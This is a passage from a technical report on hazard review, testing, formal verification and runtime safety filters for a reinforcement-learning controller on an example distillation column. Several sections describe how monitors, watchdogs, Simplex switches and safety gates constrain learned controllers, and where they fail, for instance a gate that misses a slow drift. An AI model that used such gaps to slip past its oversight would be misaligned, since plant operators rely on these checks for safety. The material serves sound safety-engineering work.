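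That calculation also assumes that the chances to find a scenario are independent, but the same people are using the same drawings each time. If 20% of scenarios depend on something nobody on the team knows, four chances leave 25% of scenarios unfound, and ten chances leave 20%.

Redundancy is also tedious, and Rushton and colleagues warn that repetition makes people less interested in suggesting causes and consequences. A tired team may save time by referring back to an earlier row, as Taylor and colleagues recommend when a consequence in one vessel reappears as a cause in the next. They add that the team should still consider the consequences afresh in each vessel, because otherwise it loses a second chance to notice what it missed.

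Having several chances to find the same hazard during a study helps less with a learned controller than with a pipe. The team can find an excessive steam setpoint when it reviews the controller, the steam line or the column, provided it remembers to list the controller as a possible cause at the last two. A harmful combination of setpoints or a long stay near a limit may come up only once, if at all.

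### Which findings apply to learned controllers

The percentages for conventional plants do not transfer to learned controllers. Suokas relied on accident reports to arrive at 71%, and the Grindsted team drew on 2,000 case histories for its hazard tree. Learned controllers in process plants have no comparable record. Review teams also know less about how these controllers fail than about how pumps and valves fail, so their reviews are probably less complete than those of conventional plants, but nobody has measured this.

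Studying procedures as well as drawings should also help with learned controllers, because it covers states that a study of normal operation leaves out. A learned controller adds its own procedures, such as switching it on, taking an analyser out of service and loading a new version. For example, applying the deviation "too early" to the step "switch the controller on after a flood" identifies the case where the controller takes over while excess liquid is still on the trays.

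The team can gain some of the missing experience during commissioning. If it had 45 deviations on its list and finds 15 more during the first months of supervised running, the desk study found at most 75% of the deviations. Because this figure comes from the team's own work on this controller, it is more relevant than any published one, and the team can use it to decide how much to trust its worksheet for the next version. The figure reflects only the states the column passed through in those months.

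Capture-recapture doesn't require an accident history either, and two small teams could try it on one controller in a few days. One team should start from guide words and the other from unsafe control actions, and they should not share a vendor briefing. Low overlap between their lists would be a clear sign that many deviations are missing. High overlap would be weaker evidence that few are missing, because both teams may have read the same few papers on how neural networks fail.

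The choice of people may matter more than in a conventional study. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, describes from experience the design engineer who answers every deviation with reasons why it can't happen, until the study becomes a conversation between that engineer and the leader. Other members can usually challenge such an engineer about a pump, but the developer of a learned controller may be the only person present who knows how the policy was trained, so the others will find it hard to contest "it would never do that". Feltoe recommends asking designers to assume that the safeguards have failed and to help the team break the design. For the column, the leader can ask the developer to assume that the policy has just raised the steam at 94 mbar, and to suggest what in the training could have led to it.

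## Searching for unlisted deviations by simulation and verification

Software can put a controller through far more situations than a review team can discuss. Suppose the policy for the example column has 20 inputs and the team describes each at ten levels. That gives 10²⁰ states, and a computer checking a million a second would need about three million years. Sequences make it worse. If feed rate, composition and temperature can each take one of ten levels every hour, an eight-hour shift has 10²⁴ possible histories from a single starting state. (The column's figures are again illustrative.)

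Most of those states cannot occur, because the readings on a column move together. If five independent causes drive all 20 readings, ten levels of each cause give 100,000 states. A simulator might run that many overnight, but a review team could not examine them all. Using *t*-way testing reduces the number but still leaves gaps between the chosen levels. Software can choose the situations instead, but it needs the policy, a model of the column and a requirement that a program can check.

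### Random simulation and clean records

In random simulation, the team draws a starting state and a series of disturbances at random, runs the policy on the simulated column for a shift, and checks whether the run met a requirement such as "differential pressure stays below 96 mbar". After many runs, the team has a set of failing runs and an estimate of the failure rate.

A test without failures does not mean a failure rate of zero. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper bound with 95% confidence:

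$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year, if a run is one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 152 |
| 300 | 1% | 11 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 33,000 | 0.009% | 0.1 |

The RL-STPA drone's 20 successful runs in calm air are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The column's steam trip is based on an assumed rate of one demand in ten years. Supporting that rate would take about 33,000 simulated shifts, or thirty years of operation, without a demand.

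One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 4,700 runs to claim a bound of one in a thousand. If the developers retrain the policy to remove the failure, the count restarts. Repeated attempts also weaken the claim. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs has a 5% chance of passing 3,000, so if developers test twenty such versions, each on fresh runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

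The bound also assumes that the runs come from the distribution of conditions the controller will meet in service, which software engineers call the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use this profile to estimate the reliability of image classifiers and similar networks, with case studies on underwater and ground vehicles. They distinguish testing that assesses reliability from testing that looks for failures, and note that most methods for testing deep networks against realistic inputs look for failures.

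If the team draws the column's disturbances from the historian to get a realistic profile, the 3,000 runs will include none at normal rate with the preheater bypassed, because the historian has no such hours. The resulting bound would not apply when someone opens the bypass. Start-ups make up 0.27% of the record, so about eight of the runs would be start-ups, and eight clean runs give a bound of only 31%. The team can avoid both problems by testing each regime separately and then weighting the results by how often the regimes occur. In each regime, 300 clean runs would give a bound of 1%. Runs that reuse the same few recorded feed upsets are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs.

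Random simulation finds common failures quickly but takes much longer to find rare ones. If the column floods in one shift out of 10,000, 3,000 simulated shifts have a 26% chance of including at least one flood.

### Falsification

Falsification replaces the random draw with an optimiser that looks for a run that breaks the requirement. It needs a score for how close each run came. *NExG* (2022), a paper on exploring neural network control systems, describes this score, called robustness, as a measure of how far a run stays from violating its specification. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run breaks it. For the flooding requirement, the robustness of a run is

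$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(96 - \Delta P(t)\bigr)$$

A run that peaks at 88 mbar scores 8, one that peaks at 95 scores 1, and one that reaches 97 scores −1. In random simulation, the first two would count as equally successful, but the optimiser uses the second run's lower score to select similar disturbances to try next.

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the problem is to find a starting state $x_0$ and an input signal *u* for which the simulated trajectory violates the requirement. Researchers commonly write this as

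$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\; \rho\bigl(\mathcal{M}(x_0, u)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the simulator, here with the policy inside it. The input signal consists of the disturbances, not the controller's setpoints, because the policy chooses those. On the column, three feed properties that change hourly give the optimiser 24 numbers to adjust over a shift.

Requirements can include time. The written intent for the column asks the controller to bring the differential pressure back when it exceeds 90 mbar. Suppose the team allows 15 minutes. Signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to temporal logic, turns this into

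$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}\,(\Delta P < 90)$$

which means that at every moment, the pressure must be below 90 mbar at some point in the next 15 minutes. The robustness is then

$$\rho = \min_t \; \max_{t \le s \le t+15} \bigl(90 - \Delta P(s)\bigr)$$

Such nested minimums and maximums, together with a complicated simulator, give a score with kinks and many local minima. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that falsifiers widely use heuristic searches that need no derivatives for this reason.

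A search takes thousands of runs, which is a problem if each run of a detailed column model takes minutes. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) guides the search with a fast approximation learned from simulated runs. Its neural network version handles only requirements about reaching a set of states, while its decision-tree version accepts general temporal requirements and does not require training a network. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also searches on a learned model and works with runs from experiments on the real system. The plant team would not flood a working column to confirm a result, so it would replay each failure on its best physics-based simulator and discard those that do not recur.

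A successful search produces a specific starting state and sequence of disturbances that cause a failure, such as flooding the column. An engineer can replay the failure and watch each setpoint, which makes it much more persuasive than a worksheet row. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the policy may be safe or the unsafe region may be so narrow that nearby runs show no sign of failure. Ten thousand runs without a failure also do not justify a bound of 3/10,000 on the failure probability, because the optimiser chose the runs instead of sampling them from the operational profile.

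### Adaptive stress testing

Falsifiers often return absurd failures, such as a feed rate that doubles every hour while the feed also turns cold. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Developers train a second agent, usually by reinforcement learning or tree search, to choose the disturbances. It earns a reward for making the system fail and loses points for every improbable disturbance along the way. In effect it looks for the failing sequence with the largest

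$$\sum_t \log p(u_t)$$

where $p(u_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance at step *t*.

Suppose hourly feed changes on the column are independent and normally distributed, and two sequences both cause flooding, one with a single surge of five standard deviations and the other with three consecutive surges of two standard deviations each. Leaving out a shared constant, their log-likelihoods are −5²/2 = −12.5 and −3 × 2²/2 = −6, so the second sequence is about 665 times as likely. A review team looking for one large upset could easily overlook it.

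The method needs the same input as falsification, plus a probability model of the disturbances, and the result depends heavily on that model. If real feed surges come in clusters, three in a row are much more likely than calculated. The method gives one likely path to failure, but it can miss the most likely one. It does not give the total probability of failure, which may be spread over many less likely paths.

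### Proofs about the network alone

Formal verification tries to cover every input in a region at once. The simplest version checks the network without a model of the plant. The engineer supplies the network, a range for each input and a property of the outputs, and the tool returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". For the column, the property might be that the policy never raises steam when the differential pressure is between 92 and 96 mbar.

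A tiny network shows how the tools work. Let *x* be a reading between 0 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.6. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *y* can be at most 2 − 0 = 2. That bound is too loose to prove anything, because it combines the largest first term with the smallest second term, which occur at different values of *x*. Splitting the range helps. Below *x* = 0.5 the bound is 1, and between 0.5 and 0.75 and again between 0.75 and 1 it is 1.5. Three pieces therefore prove the property. (The true maximum is 1.)

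Larger networks need far more pieces. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network against linear input and output limits is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools depend on the fact that most units stay on or stay off over a small input region.

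Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven of these tools competed on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The largest was an image classifier, which no tool necessarily verified. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Wooding (2026) announced the next round for July 2026 in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

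The size of the input region affects the difficulty of verification as much as the size of the network does. One benchmark has 3,072 inputs, but each may change by only 1/255 of its range. A plant team would want to vary 200 inputs across much of their operating range, so even a policy network with a few thousand parameters is harder to verify than its parameter count suggests.

SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, samples a network's inputs, refines the extremes it finds, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from SobolBox under strict rules, and 437 when they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. Many of the extra cases may be borderline, since the organisers found that rounding could make the same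 input break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Even so, the counts are a good reason not to treat a failed search as a proof. Some proofs in the competition were also wrong. CORA, NNV and NeuralSAT, which aim for actual proofs, each had between 17 and 20 incorrect results or missing counterexamples under the looser rule, so a plant should confirm an important proof with a second tool.

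Checking the network alone works quite well for the reversed gain. One aerospace benchmark in the competition tests whether a network's estimate of a component's remaining life moves consistently in one direction as its inputs shift. A plant team could similarly check that a higher bottoms impurity never makes the policy lower the steam setpoint while the column is well below flooding. Unlike calculating slopes at a few hundred states, a proof would cover the whole region. The proof would not show that the column stays below 96 mbar, because that also depends on the column's response.

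### The network together with the plant

To prove a property of the column, a tool has to analyze the network and plant together as a closed loop. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible plant states, bounds the outputs the network could produce for that set, uses the plant equations to bound the states at the next control step, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the flooding region, no state in the starting set can lead to flooding within the period checked.

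The sets have to be slightly too large so that they miss nothing, and the excess builds up. Suppose the column starts between 79 and 81 mbar and the analysis widens the range by 3% a minute, even though the real column stays steady. After 94 minutes the top of the range reaches 96 mbar. The tool can then no longer rule out flooding and returns "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the controller.

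Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 systems of this kind. The table shows six of them.

| System | Plant states | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | One tool verified it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes; a third could not decide |
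| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | Two tools verified it, in 67 seconds and 14 minutes; a third could not decide |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool verified it, for a smaller range of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool could decide |

For the cart, the tool cut the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, leaving under 3% of the original volume. For the quadrotor, the slower tool divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces. In the docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed sets grew out of control.

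None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 systems a year earlier. The tools that took part in both years solved nearly the same problems each time, although one cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The example column is well beyond this range. A model with two states for each of 30 trays has 60 states, the column's policy may read more than 200 values, and a shift has 480 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) listed plants that are high-dimensional, nonlinear or stochastic as open problems, and a distillation column is all three. A team could verify the loop on a reduced model of the column with five or six states, but the proof would hold only for that model.

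All 12 systems are vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, pendulums or similar mechanical devices. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) comes closer to a process plant, with nine simulated systems that include an exothermic reactor, a steam condenser and a water tank. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning replace model predictive control on the reactor and conventional feedback loops on the other two. The researchers tried several learning algorithms and reward functions and kept the best controller for each system, so these controllers are probably better than a plant's first attempt would be. Verification results for a neural controller on a distillation column are hard to find.

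Developers can make a controller easier to verify by training it differently. In a robot navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of uncertain states. A plant that wants proofs should therefore ask for them before the vendor trains the controller.

Dong and colleagues question whether proofs are the right goal, arguing that every practical application accepts some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold. That seems right for flooding, which results in some off-specification product. If the consequence were a ruptured vessel, simulated runs could hardly show that the probability was low enough, so a proof about even a simple model would be worth having.

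### Known hazards and new ones

All of these methods can find only violations of a written requirement, and only in behavior that the model includes. When the preheater is bypassed, the column's lower trays flood at a total differential pressure of 88 mbar. If the requirement only limits the total to 96 mbar, a run at 89 mbar passes despite the flooding, as does every similar run. The methods also cannot reveal reboiler wear unless the model includes it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists similar difficulties as current challenges in verifying learned systems: scalability, the limited range of properties that engineers can express, and useful abstractions of the environment in reinforcement learning.

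Small modelling choices can reverse the result of verification. In the competition, three tools verified the controller of a single pendulum, and a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The controller's output was updated every 0.05 seconds in the other three analyses, as the problem specified, but continuously in the immrax analysis. The column's controller writes a setpoint every minute, so a model in which it acts continuously could miss a real violation or report a false one.

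Automated search is therefore best at finding new causes and sequences for hazards already on the list. It might find that three moderate feed surges flood the column, for example, when the team had listed flooding but not that sequence. New kinds of hazard turn up occasionally, mostly when an engineer notices something in a strange run that the requirement didn't cover, such as steam and reflux swinging in opposite directions every few minutes. Broad requirements make this more likely. For instance, the team can flag any run in which a variable leaves its historical range or a setpoint reverses direction more than ten times an hour, although many of these runs will be harmless.

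### From failed runs to list entries

A search can return hundreds of failed runs, many nearly identical, so the team needs to group them before it can use them. The RL-STPA labels "too weak" and "too strong" describe the policy's error but not the state in which it occurred. The following procedure is a proposal for the example column, not a published method.

1. Remove the disturbances from a failed run one at a time, and leave out each one that the flood does not need.
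2. Find the last minute at which different setpoints would have prevented the flood, by rerunning the simulation from earlier and earlier points.
3. Record the state of the column at that minute and how the policy's setpoints differed from the ones that would have worked.
4. Group runs with the same wrong output in a similar state, even if the disturbances before it were different.
5. Run new simulations around each group to find where the failure begins and ends.

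The second step also separates the controller's failures from the plant's. If the column had its normal margin when the disturbance arrived and no setpoints could then have prevented the flood, the plant needs a trip or a larger column, and the run is not a controller deviation. If the controller had already used up that margin, the run belongs under prolonged operation at constraints.

Suppose a search produces 200 floods. The result might look like this:

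| Wrong output and state | Runs | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Steam raised above 92 mbar while the feed rate is rising | 131 | New cause for an existing entry |
| Steam and reflux raised together just after an analyser returns from calibration | 48 | New entry |
| Steam held constant for ten minutes after the operator hands over control at 91 mbar | 17 | New entry |
| No setpoints could have prevented the flood | 4 | Passed to the team that reviews the trip |

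The team can decide between a new entry and a new cause by checking whether the actions already on the worksheet would have prevented the failure. If a planned block on steam increases above 92 mbar would prevent the failure in all 131 runs in the first group, that group needs no row of its own. The block would not prevent the failures in the third group, where the policy fails to lower the steam.

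The number of runs in a group is a poor measure of its importance. An optimiser that finds a weak point keeps returning to it, so the group of 131 runs may represent a rarer event than the group of 17. To rank the groups, the team has to go back to random simulation and count how often each group's event occurs under realistic conditions, with separate tests for rare states such as a handover at 91 mbar.

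## Limiting the controller's outputs instead of listing its behaviour

Listing a policy's behaviour or searching for its failures takes a lot of work, and much of it must be repeated when the developers retrain the network. A review team can avoid some of this work if engineers enforce limits on the controller's outputs outside the network. The team then studies the plant as if the controller could send any signal within those limits, regardless of its policy. HAZOP teams already treat valves this way when they assume that a steam valve sticks open and work out the consequences, without predicting which part of the valve will fail.

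### Four premises

The argument for this kind of review depends on four premises:

1. The controller can affect the plant only through its outputs.
2. Something outside the network keeps those outputs within limits, whatever the network calculates.
3. The team can work out the worst effect of any signal within the limits.
4. That worst effect is acceptable, or separate safeguards make it acceptable.

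If all four are true, nothing the network does can cause unacceptable harm. None of them depends on the network's parameters, so the conclusion still holds after retraining. Some recent safety proofs have the same structure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls its proof "policy-agnostic" because it relies only on a backup controller and an analysis of the dynamics model's uncertainty.

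The team can easily check the first premise on the example column by asking which points in the DCS the controller's software may write to. These should be three setpoints and no alarm settings. The controller's on-screen forecasts can also mislead an operator, and no output limit prevents that.

The second premise requires limits in the DCS or another separate system, because a limit inside the vendor's own package could change with the next version. The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, because "any signal" includes any sequence of setpoints over hours.

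### From value limits to fallback

A value limit is the simplest device. For example, the DCS might accept steam setpoints from 9 to 11 tonnes an hour and replace anything higher with 11. But if the controller writes 500, an obvious fault, replacing it with 11 would leave the column at its highest permitted steam flow. It is safer to treat such a number as a failure and take control away from the software.

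A rate limit restricts how fast a setpoint can change. Suppose a faulty policy sends all three setpoints to the limits that raise differential pressure most, and the column responds with a time constant of ten minutes. If the setpoints jump, the differential pressure passes the 90 mbar alarm after about 7 minutes and the column floods after 18. If rate limits spread the moves over five minutes, the times become 10 and 21 minutes, so the operator still has only 11 minutes to respond. Spreading the moves over an hour would give the operator 19 minutes, but it would also slow the steam cuts that prevent flooding. The team might therefore set a lower rate limit for increases than for cuts.

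A watchdog is a timer that detects when the controller stops sending updates. The controller's computer sends the DCS a number that changes every minute, and each change resets the timer. If the number stays the same for three minutes, the DCS takes over. The program that calculates the setpoints should generate the number, because a separate program could keep updating it after the calculation has stopped. A watchdog cannot detect a wrong setpoint that arrives on time.

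The DCS then needs a fallback. Keeping the last setpoints is simple, but it leaves the steam at 11 tonnes an hour if that was the last value. Returning to conventional control is usually better if the conventional loops can recover the column from the state the learned controller left it in. If a feed surge raises the differential pressure by 0.5 mbar a minute and a steam cut takes eight minutes to stop the rise, the fallback has to take over by 92 mbar to prevent flooding at 96 mbar.

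A design called Simplex makes this decision automatically. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a 20-year-old architecture for process-control systems. A decision module monitors the plant and switches from the advanced controller to a simpler baseline controller. Engineers certify both the module and the baseline controller beforehand. The baseline controller does not have to perform as well as the advanced one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For the column, it only has to prevent flooding, even if both products go off specification.

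Certifying the fallback controller can be difficult too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace this certification with checks during operation and demonstrate the method on robots and simulated F-16s. There also needs to be a rule for switching back to the neural network. According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the fallback in the traditional design stays in charge permanently once it takes over. On the column, an operator could decide when to switch back, which would prevent the two controllers from repeatedly handing over to each other.

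### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the controller's action when a plant model predicts a violation. Unlike a switch, it can make a small correction and leave the learned controller in charge. In its simplest form, it solves

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,u) \in S$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the policy's action, *U* is the set of permitted actions, *x* is the plant's state, *f* is a model that predicts the next state, and *S* is the set of safe states. If the policy's action keeps the predicted state in *S*, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest action that does.

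Suppose that at 80 mbar the policy sets steam to 10.8 tonnes an hour, reflux to 56 tonnes an hour and column pressure to 4.8 bar. A model that uses only the steady effects of each setpoint predicts 92.2 mbar, which is above the safe set's limit of 90 mbar. If the filter measures each change as a share of the distance between the setpoint's normal value and its limit, it changes the setpoints to 10.67, 54.9 and 4.84. If it measures changes in tonnes an hour and bar, it hardly alters the reflux and raises the pressure to 4.92 bar. The smallest change therefore depends on the units, and the review team should know which units the developers chose.

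*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains why *S* cannot contain every state within the constraints. At 95 mbar the column has not flooded, but if the feed is rising, any permitted steam cut may act too late to prevent flooding. Every state in *S* must allow some permitted action that keeps the plant in *S*. Engineers can calculate the largest such set on a grid of states, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method is impractical for a column model with 60 of them.

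A predictive safety filter avoids that calculation. At each step it plans several moves ahead and looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's action, respects the constraints, and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller can hold the plant. Its protection depends on several assumptions:

- The model is accurate, or its errors stay within a known bound.
- The filter knows the plant's state. On the column it would have to estimate the liquid composition on most trays, because few plants measure it.
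- Disturbances stay within the bound the developers assumed.
- The simple controller really can hold the plant in the final set.

When no safe action exists, developers can let the filter exceed a constraint at a high penalty. For convex problems, such as those with linear models and linear limits, Schoellig and colleagues note that a large enough linear penalty allows violations only when the original constraints are impossible to satisfy. This is stricter than the column's reward, which allows violations whenever they increase the total reward. But the column is strongly nonlinear near its flood point, so this result is not guaranteed to apply there.

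A filter can also make the same mistakes as the policy if it uses the same predictor or reads the same blocked pressure tapping. It needs its own model of flooding and its own transmitter on a separate tapping.

### Harm within the limits

Limiting each setpoint separately does not limit their combined effect, so three setpoints that are each within range can still flood the column together. Narrower ranges can prevent this, but they are expensive. To keep every combination below 90 mbar during a feed surge that adds 4 mbar, the team would have to cut the three ranges to about a third of their width, which means at most 10.3 tonnes an hour of steam, at most 53 of reflux, and a pressure of at least 4.87 bar. The column could then never run above 86 mbar with a steady feed. If the plant bought the controller to run at 89 mbar, and profit rises evenly from 80 mbar upwards, it would lose at least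 a third of the benefit.

A joint limit gives the controller more freedom. The DCS adds up the expected effects of the three setpoints and keeps the total below 6 mbar, so steam could reach about 10.85 tonnes an hour if the other two setpoints stayed normal. The limit would still hold the column to 86 mbar, because it reserves 4 mbar for a surge that may not come. A limit that varies with the feed could recover that margin, but it would depend on the feed meter.

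Small permitted moves can also add up over time. Many control loops behave roughly like a second-order process, in which a disturbed variable swings around its final value before settling. The damping ratio ζ describes how quickly the swings die out. At ζ = 0.1, each swing is about half as large as the previous one in the same direction. If the setpoint itself oscillates, the process multiplies the size of the oscillation by

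$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2 + (2\zeta r)^2}}$$

where *r* is the frequency of the oscillation divided by the natural frequency of the process. With ζ = 0.1 and *r* = 1, the factor is 1/0.2 = 5, so a 1% swing becomes 5%.

Suppose the column's pressure loop is badly tuned, with a damping ratio of 0.1 and a natural period of 20 minutes. The policy moves the pressure setpoint back and forth between 4.65 and 4.75 bar once every 20 minutes. After about five cycles, the actual pressure swings between roughly 4.45 and 4.95 bar, falling well below 4.6 bar even though the setpoint never does. Retuning the loop is a better solution than a rate limit, which would have to be below 0.016 bar a minute to reduce this swing and would make a useful move of 0.4 bar take at least 25 minutes.

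Resonance also shows how a team could do the third premise's calculation. In a linear process with this damping ratio, a signal that stays within 1% of its average can produce a swing of at most about 6.4%. The signal that produces the largest swing jumps between the two ends of its range in time with the process. Engineers can calculate this bound from a model of the loop, without knowing anything about the policy. They cannot do this near the flood point, where the response changes sign.

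A controller that fails to act stays within every value and rate limit, and the watchdog detects no fault as long as fresh numbers arrive. A filter can catch a missing steam cut because it also checks the predicted effect of an unchanged setpoint. A value limit can also prevent the correct action. If a surge is driving the column's differential pressure towards 104 mbar, the largest permitted steam cut, from 10 to 9 tonnes an hour, lowers it by 7 mbar to 97 mbar, which is still above the flood point.

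### Hobbs's analysis of a filtered autopilot

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* examines how the filter itself can act unsafely. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another flown by a human pilot. A safety filter provides what they call run-time assurance by making the smallest change to the network's commands that keeps the aircraft apart and inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and hands control to a safety pilot on board if any of them goes outside its limits. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

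The network's unsafe actions include sending a dangerous command, sending no command, and sending one too early or too late. The analysis produced five requirements for the network's output and 16 for the filter's. The table gives some of the filter requirements, and its last column is this report's own adaptation of them to the distillation column.

| How the filter acts unsafely | Requirement for the aircraft | Equivalent for the column |
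|---|---|---|
| It sends an unsafe command because the aircraft is outside its design range | Protect the aircraft throughout the range the monitor allows | Cover every regime in which the controller may run |
| It sends an unsafe command because a position report is wrong | Check inputs against their history and physical limits, and alert the pilot | Compare differential pressure with a value calculated from the flows |
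| It sends a command too late because the calculation overruns | Finish within part of the time available | Finish well within the minute |
| It sends no command because no safe one exists | Alert the pilot | Sound an alarm and start the fallback |
| It is switched back on after a limit has already been broken | Check the limits and warn the crew first | Refuse to restart above 90 mbar without a recovery procedure |

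Requiring the filter to intervene only when necessary guards against the opposite error of overriding safe outputs. Hobbs and colleagues also want designers to set acceptable rates for missed violations and unnecessary interventions. In a plant, both rates affect whether operators will leave the filter switched on.

The filter does not cover some risks, such as the lead aircraft's turbulent wake. That risk grows the longer the second aircraft stays in the wake, much like the risk of running the column near a limit for a long time. Hobbs and colleagues leave the wake to the safety pilot, who can check the instruments by looking out of the window. A plant operator who sees only screens cannot check them independently in this way.

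The test had not taken place, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage. They did not analyse the same aircraft without a filter, so their work does not measure how much the filter shortened the list. Still, it is easier to specify and test a filter's inputs, deadline and alarms than to explain a policy's parameters.

### Violations and lost performance in recent tests

A distillation experiment from July 2026 shows that a model-based check can have drawbacks. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set the purity targets of a simulated column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and tested nine constraints. If it found a violation, it blocked the change and used the last accepted target.

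The gate limited the worst failures. In one set of ten runs with a 20% increase in feed, it reduced the median cumulative purity error over the hour from 6.40 to 0.49. But 534 of its 590 interventions occurred because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one low-feed operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the gate rejected the specification itself and had no earlier target to use.

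This is a particular problem for controllers whose economic benefit comes from running the process at its constraints. If the economic target and the filter's limit are both 90 mbar, ordinary variation will trigger the filter constantly. The filter's limit has to lie between the target and the trip, far enough from the trip for the filter to work.

The gate also missed a slow drift at first, because each small change looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too. In one case the gate then blocked the language model from returning to the specification, because the simulation predicted an impossible flow. Falling back to a fixed, tested action would be better than falling back to the last accepted one.

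Rosenthal tested a language model, not a policy network, and reported the work in a single-author preprint. The gate also had an advantage it could not have in a real plant, because it copied the exact state of the simulated column and used the same equations, lacking only knowledge of future disturbances. Even so, most of the problems came from how the limits, targets and fallback interacted, which would also matter with a policy network.

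Gerold and Lucia study a case closer to a learned process controller. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* describes a method that simulates each action of a reinforcement-learning controller and replaces unsafe actions with those of a backup controller. The method adjusts its safety margin according to the uncertainty to reduce unnecessary interventions. The announcement gives no violation rates or performance losses.

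Research outside process control gives clearer numbers. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a filter on a simulated cart that balances a pole. It reports violations in 23% of time steps without the filter and none with it, at almost the same score (88.5 and 88.6). Penalising violations in the reward instead left them at 21.8% and cut the average score to 54.4. These are averages of only three training runs. The paper identifies prediction error as the main predictor of how well the filter works, which is discouraging for a column whose model is weakest near flooding.

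In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues also found no loss of performance in simulated robot tasks, and no violations during training. They recommend the most permissive safe filter available. The filter has to be in place during training as well. The 2025 preprint cites earlier studies in which policies that did not account for a filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions.

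Other methods change the controller itself. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that a network imitating a cautious predictive controller on a simulated reactor had no violations and calculated about 35 times faster than that controller. This evidence applies only to the network tested. The action correction by Durkin and colleagues follows a learned cost surface and has no explicit constraints, so it may improve control but does not set a limit that a team could use for the second premise.

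### Effect on the deviation list

The table applies these results to the example column. The table's last column assumes that the filter protects the 90 mbar limit, has its own transmitter, and meets the assumptions about its model and disturbances.

| Deviation | With value limits, rate limits, a watchdog and fallback | With a filter as well |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd or missing setpoint | Removed, if the fallback works from that state | Removed |
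| Sudden exploratory move | Shrunk to the permitted size and speed | Removed if it would break the 90 mbar limit |
| Three setpoints that flood the column together | Remains, unless the ranges are narrow | Removed |
| Steam not lowered as differential pressure rises | Remains | Removed, if the filter acts early enough |
| Setpoint swings in time with a control loop | Remains | Shrunk, if the model includes the loop |
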